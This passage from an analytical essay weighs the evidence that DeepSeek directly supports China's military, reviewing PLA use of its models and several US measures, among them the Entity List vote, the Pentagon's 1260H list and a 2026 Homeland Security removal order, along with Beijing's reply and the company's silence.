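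The best-known piece of hardware is the P60, a combat-support vehicle that the state arms maker Norinco unveiled in February 2025. It can drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour, and Reuters described it as "powered by DeepSeek". DeepSeek had released V3 and R1 only weeks earlier, so Norinco is very unlikely to have designed the vehicle around either model. Both models handle only text, so other software probably does the driving, while DeepSeek's model may interpret orders. Norinco and DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions.

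Unveiling a product does not mean it has been deployed. Reuters could not establish whether all the products in its review existed, and neither Jamestown nor CSET identifies a weapon in service that runs on DeepSeek. The PLA very likely has some of these models on its office computers by now, but there is much less reason to think that it uses them to choose targets.

### From use to supply

Military use of a model is weak evidence that its developer helped. Baptista's Reuters report, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026), covers more than 80 Chinese papers and patents that show military researchers training their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Neither company offers its models in China, and nobody concludes that they willingly support the PLA. Haver also found PLA patent applications that refer to Meta's Llama and Anthropic's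 Claude.

Even when a tender names a company, the buyer may not be seeking that company's technology. In 2024 a research institute of China's state shipbuilder asked for a tool with an "OpenAI interface". The phrase is common shorthand for a standard way of connecting to language models, which DeepSeek's own service also supports, though Haver took it as a sign that the institute was probably seeking OpenAI's technology.

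The comparison with American companies is limited because Beijing can pressure DeepSeek in ways it can't pressure Meta. Other Chinese developers are a better comparison. Military notices also name Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax's models. If being named proved direct support for the military, it would prove it for all of these companies.

McFaul and Bresnick argue that anything that slows China's commercial laboratories, such as chip controls, should also slow the PLA, because those laboratories produce the country's best models and the PLA is adopting them. This argument doesn't require DeepSeek to be a contractor. PLA researchers also credit DeepSeek's efficient design with making advanced reasoning possible on weaker Chinese chips, so the company may have helped the military a great deal through its commercial work alone. This is a good argument for treating DeepSeek as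 strategically important, but it applies equally to Alibaba and does not support the official's claim that DeepSeek does more than publish its models.

The allegation about Zhipu is closer to evidence of direct support because it involves contact between people. The House committees identified visitors to Zhipu's headquarters as associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force, which they understand to handle signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. The latest visit was in August 2026. According to Prokerala, the committees had only moderate confidence in the channel and did not say what the visitors discussed. The visitors might have been commissioning work or just watching a sales demonstration.

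The committees received classified briefings and published an allegation of this kind about Zhipu but not about DeepSeek. This is mild evidence that they had no equally good case against DeepSeek, unless they put it in the classified annex.

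## What the US government did next, and who replied

Since the official spoke to Reuters, the US government has taken or prepared several formal measures that affect Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek. None seems to have come with a published finding that DeepSeek supports China's military. The lack of a finding is weaker evidence that DeepSeek doesn't support the military than it may seem, because some of the measures have nothing to do with whom a company supplies.

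| Measure | Legal test | Published grounds | Military support among them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List, approved in 2025 but held back | Specific facts suggesting a threat to US security or foreign policy | None | Unknown |
| Law of December 2025 | None; Congress can simply name a product | None reported | Not reported |
| Section 1260H list, June 2026 | PLA ownership or control, or a contribution to China's defence industry | A list of names | DeepSeek is probably not listed |
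| Homeland Security order, July 2026 | A risk of spying or sabotage through the product | Data exposure, Chinese legal powers, software flaws | No |

### A blacklisting approved and then held back

Exporters need a licence to send American goods, software or technology to foreign parties on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury vote on additions. To add a company, they need specific facts that give them reasonable cause to believe it is acting against US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so.

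In 2025 this committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the list. Approval normally leads to a listing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Reuters first reported the approval in June 2026, and said the companies had not been listed because the Trump administration did not want to escalate tensions with Beijing. DeepSeek had probably still not been listed by late October, since press accounts of that month's Homeland Security order described earlier US action without mentioning a listing.

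The vote is evidence that several departments considered DeepSeek a security problem, but they may not have had the PLA in mind, because the test is broad. Using shell companies to get H100s, which the official also alleged, would probably meet it. When Commerce listed DeepSeek's rival Zhipu in January 2025, it said publicly that Zhipu was advancing China's military modernisation through AI research, but it has published no such reason for DeepSeek.

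The vote also may not be independent of the official's claim. The State Department, where the official worked, has a seat on the committee, and its representative may have presented the same information.

### The December 2025 law

Congress passed a law in December 2025 directed at the use of DeepSeek in intelligence agencies' national security systems, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). National security systems are the government computers that handle intelligence, military command and classified information.

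Congress can ban a product from government computers without first proving anything about the company that makes it, as it did with the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2017. The reason to ban DeepSeek is that it stores its users' data in China. No American spy agency would want its analysts typing questions into a chatbot hosted there, even if the company had no connection to the PLA.

### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

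Of the four measures, the Section 1260H list most closely matches the official's allegation. It identifies "Chinese military companies" that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. A company qualifies if the PLA owns or controls it, if it acts on the PLA's behalf, or if it is a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry.

The last category is so wide that a company can fall into it if it is located in a military-civil fusion zone or has a research partnership with China's industry ministry, without selling anything to the armed forces. The Pentagon publishes the names but not the evidence, so even a listing would not establish that a company had directly supported the PLA.

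In February the government posted a version of the 2026 update in the Federal Register that added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD and removed CXMT and another memory-chip maker, then withdrew it shortly afterwards. The Pentagon would not comment. According to *Chinese Company Names Suddenly 'Withdrawn' From Federal US Government List* (2026), the administration had reportedly shelved several technology measures against China a day earlier, ahead of a planned meeting between Trump and Xi.

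The version the Pentagon announced on 8 June has 188 companies. They include Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, CXMT and the robot maker Unitree, according to *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree* (Stan, 2026). A ban that took effect the same month prevents the Pentagon from signing contracts directly with companies on the list.

Stan does not mention DeepSeek among the additions, and it is probably not on the list, since adding China's best-known AI company would have made headlines. Its apparent absence is mild evidence in its favour, because the Pentagon was evidently willing to list large Chinese AI developers and had a wide category to put them in. But the Pentagon may have doubted that DeepSeek "operates" in the United States, where it has much less business than Alibaba does. The CXMT episode also suggests that evidence is not the only thing that decides who is on the list, since CXMT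 is unlikely to have stopped being a military company in February and become one again by June.

### The Homeland Security order

Homeland Security Secretary Mullin's order is the only one of these measures that names DeepSeek and gives reasons in public. It is dated 24 July 2026, but the department did not release it until 19 October, and it appeared in the Federal Register the next day.

Mullin used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under this law, a council of federal agencies uses public and secret information to examine whether a supplier or product is a security risk to the government, then makes a recommendation. Homeland Security decides for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence agencies and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security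 Act*, 2025).

An order under the Act depends on the risk that someone could use a product to steal data from government systems, spy on them or sabotage them. The supplier's other customers matter only if they increase that risk, so an order does not imply that a company supplies weapons to anyone. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* describes the first order, issued in 2025 against Acronis, a cybersecurity company based in Switzerland.

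Mullin's order requires civilian agencies to do two things:

- Stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, including through approved product lists and online marketplaces.
- Remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, along with other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models, unless they obtain an exception.

Agencies had 60 days from the order's issue to request an exception. If the 60 days began on 24 July, they ended about four weeks before the public learned of the order. Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

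Bot Mutiny quotes the reasons given in the order. Mullin describes DeepSeek as "a foreign, privately-owned company" with servers in China, where the government's cyber and intelligence agencies have broad legal powers to access private companies' infrastructure. He warns that opening an account gives DeepSeek personal information, and that officials' prompts could provide useful intelligence about Americans or government programmes. He also cites research that found critical vulnerabilities in the iPhone app, and adds that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

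Most of these grounds apply only to DeepSeek's own app and servers. If an American contractor runs V4 on a machine in Virginia, no prompts go to China, so the case for removing the contractor's product depends on possible malware or other flaws in the model. Mullin is most tentative on that point, using the word "may".

None of the quoted grounds mentions the PLA, and Johnson summarises the order in similar terms. This omission is very weak evidence that DeepSeek does not support the military. Mullin's job was to protect federal computers, and the exposure of their data to China was enough to justify the order. Proof of an arrangement with a PLA institute would have strengthened his case by tying DeepSeek more closely to people who want to break into those computers. But he did not need it, and he could not have published it in the Federal Register if the evidence was secret.

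The phrase "privately-owned" is accurate, since Liang controls DeepSeek, but it isn't a concession, because it describes the company's owners and not its customers. Privately owned companies can supply militaries, as General Atomics does with the Predator drone.

Moolenaar, the House Select Committee's chairman, welcomed the order without mentioning the military. In Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), he called DeepSeek a tool for the Chinese Communist Party "to spy, steal, and subvert export controls". He knew about the PLA's use of DeepSeek's models, having written about it in January, but his statement was only three sentences long. In the last sentence, he promoted his No Adversarial AI Act, a bill that would keep AI models from all "foreign adversary" countries out of federal systems.

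In November, Moolenaar and the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee again called for restrictions that go beyond DeepSeek. According to Prokerala, they want Chinese models kept out of federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, and a standard that would let buyers find out which model a product uses. In the foreword to their report, the chairmen compare Chinese AI to Huawei's network equipment, which spread through American networks because it was cheap and worked well. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of the programme to replace that equipment at $5 billion. The chairmen's argument is about American dependence on Chinese technology, so it would apply equally if DeepSeek refused all military work.

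### Beijing answered, and a headline credited DeepSeek

China's Foreign Ministry responded on 20 October. Asked about the ban, spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposes "the overstretching of the concept of national security" and would protect the rights of Chinese companies, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). In the reported remarks, she did not address any of the grounds for the ban or mention the PLA.

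DeepSeek did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. But Fortune published nearly the same text as Chan (2026) under the headline *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*, which attributed Mao's words about national security to the company. Anyone who read only the headline would think DeepSeek had contested the ban.

The ministry had been more specific about user data in February 2025, when South Korean ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers. It said that the Chinese government had never asked companies to collect or store data illegally, and never would. That statement does not rule out lawful demands for data, which Chinese law allows in many circumstances.

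### DeepSeek's silence

Journalists have asked DeepSeek for comment on related stories at least four times without getting an answer:

- In February 2025, the Associated Press asked about the China Mobile code on its login page.
- In June 2025, Reuters asked about its privacy practices for the story containing the official's allegations.
- In October 2025, Reuters sent questions for its review of Chinese military research and procurement.
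- In October 2026, the Associated Press asked about the Homeland Security order.

Both Reuters stories were mainly about China's military, but the question Reuters reported asking DeepSeek in June 2025 was about privacy. In October 2026 the Associated Press said only that DeepSeek did not "immediately" respond, which may mean the company had a few hours to reply. The closest DeepSeek has come to publishing a position on military use is its early licence, which prohibited such use. The company dropped that restriction in January 2025.

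Other Chinese companies have publicly denied similar accusations, so a Chinese AI company can evidently do so. In January 2025 Zhipu objected to its Entity List designation, saying the decision had no factual basis. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of helping the Chinese military target the United States, and Alibaba dismissed the claims as nonsense.

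It is less clear that a denial helps. The Pentagon put Alibaba on its list seven months after the company issued one. Zhipu also issued a denial, but if the House committees are right about its channel to a PLA cyber unit, it has closer military contacts than anyone has shown for DeepSeek, which kept quiet.

There are at least four plausible reasons for DeepSeek's silence.

DeepSeek habitually says little, even about news that isn't embarrassing, such as its second funding round, of which it disclosed no details. It also had no outside investors to reassure until 2026, whereas Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong. But DeepSeek's researchers will answer an accusation when they want something that depends on the answer. When the journal *Nature* reviewed the R1 paper in 2025, they told the referees that they had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

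Anything DeepSeek says about its customers or chips could be used against it in a later investigation, so a lawyer might well advise it to save its arguments for official proceedings. The 2018 Act allows a company to object privately before an order is issued, but it is unclear from Bot Mutiny's account whether DeepSeek did.

A company whose founder has met Xi can't easily announce that it would refuse to help China's armed forces. Alibaba was still able to reject an allegation, but that allegation was specifically about American targets, so Alibaba could deny it without disowning the PLA in general. The official's claim against DeepSeek is so vague that a full denial would come closer to disowning the PLA.

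If DeepSeek has a contract with a PLA institute, it would have to confirm the contract, lie about it or say nothing. Saying nothing is safest, and Chinese secrecy law might require it.

The first three would keep a company quiet whether it was innocent or guilty. Suppose, for illustration, that DeepSeek would ignore these questions 80% of the time if it gave the military no direct support and 95% of the time if it did. Someone who initially thought direct support was 30% likely should raise that to about 34% after learning that the company had not replied. Further unanswered emails would add very little evidence, because they probably all reflect the same policy of not talking to the press.
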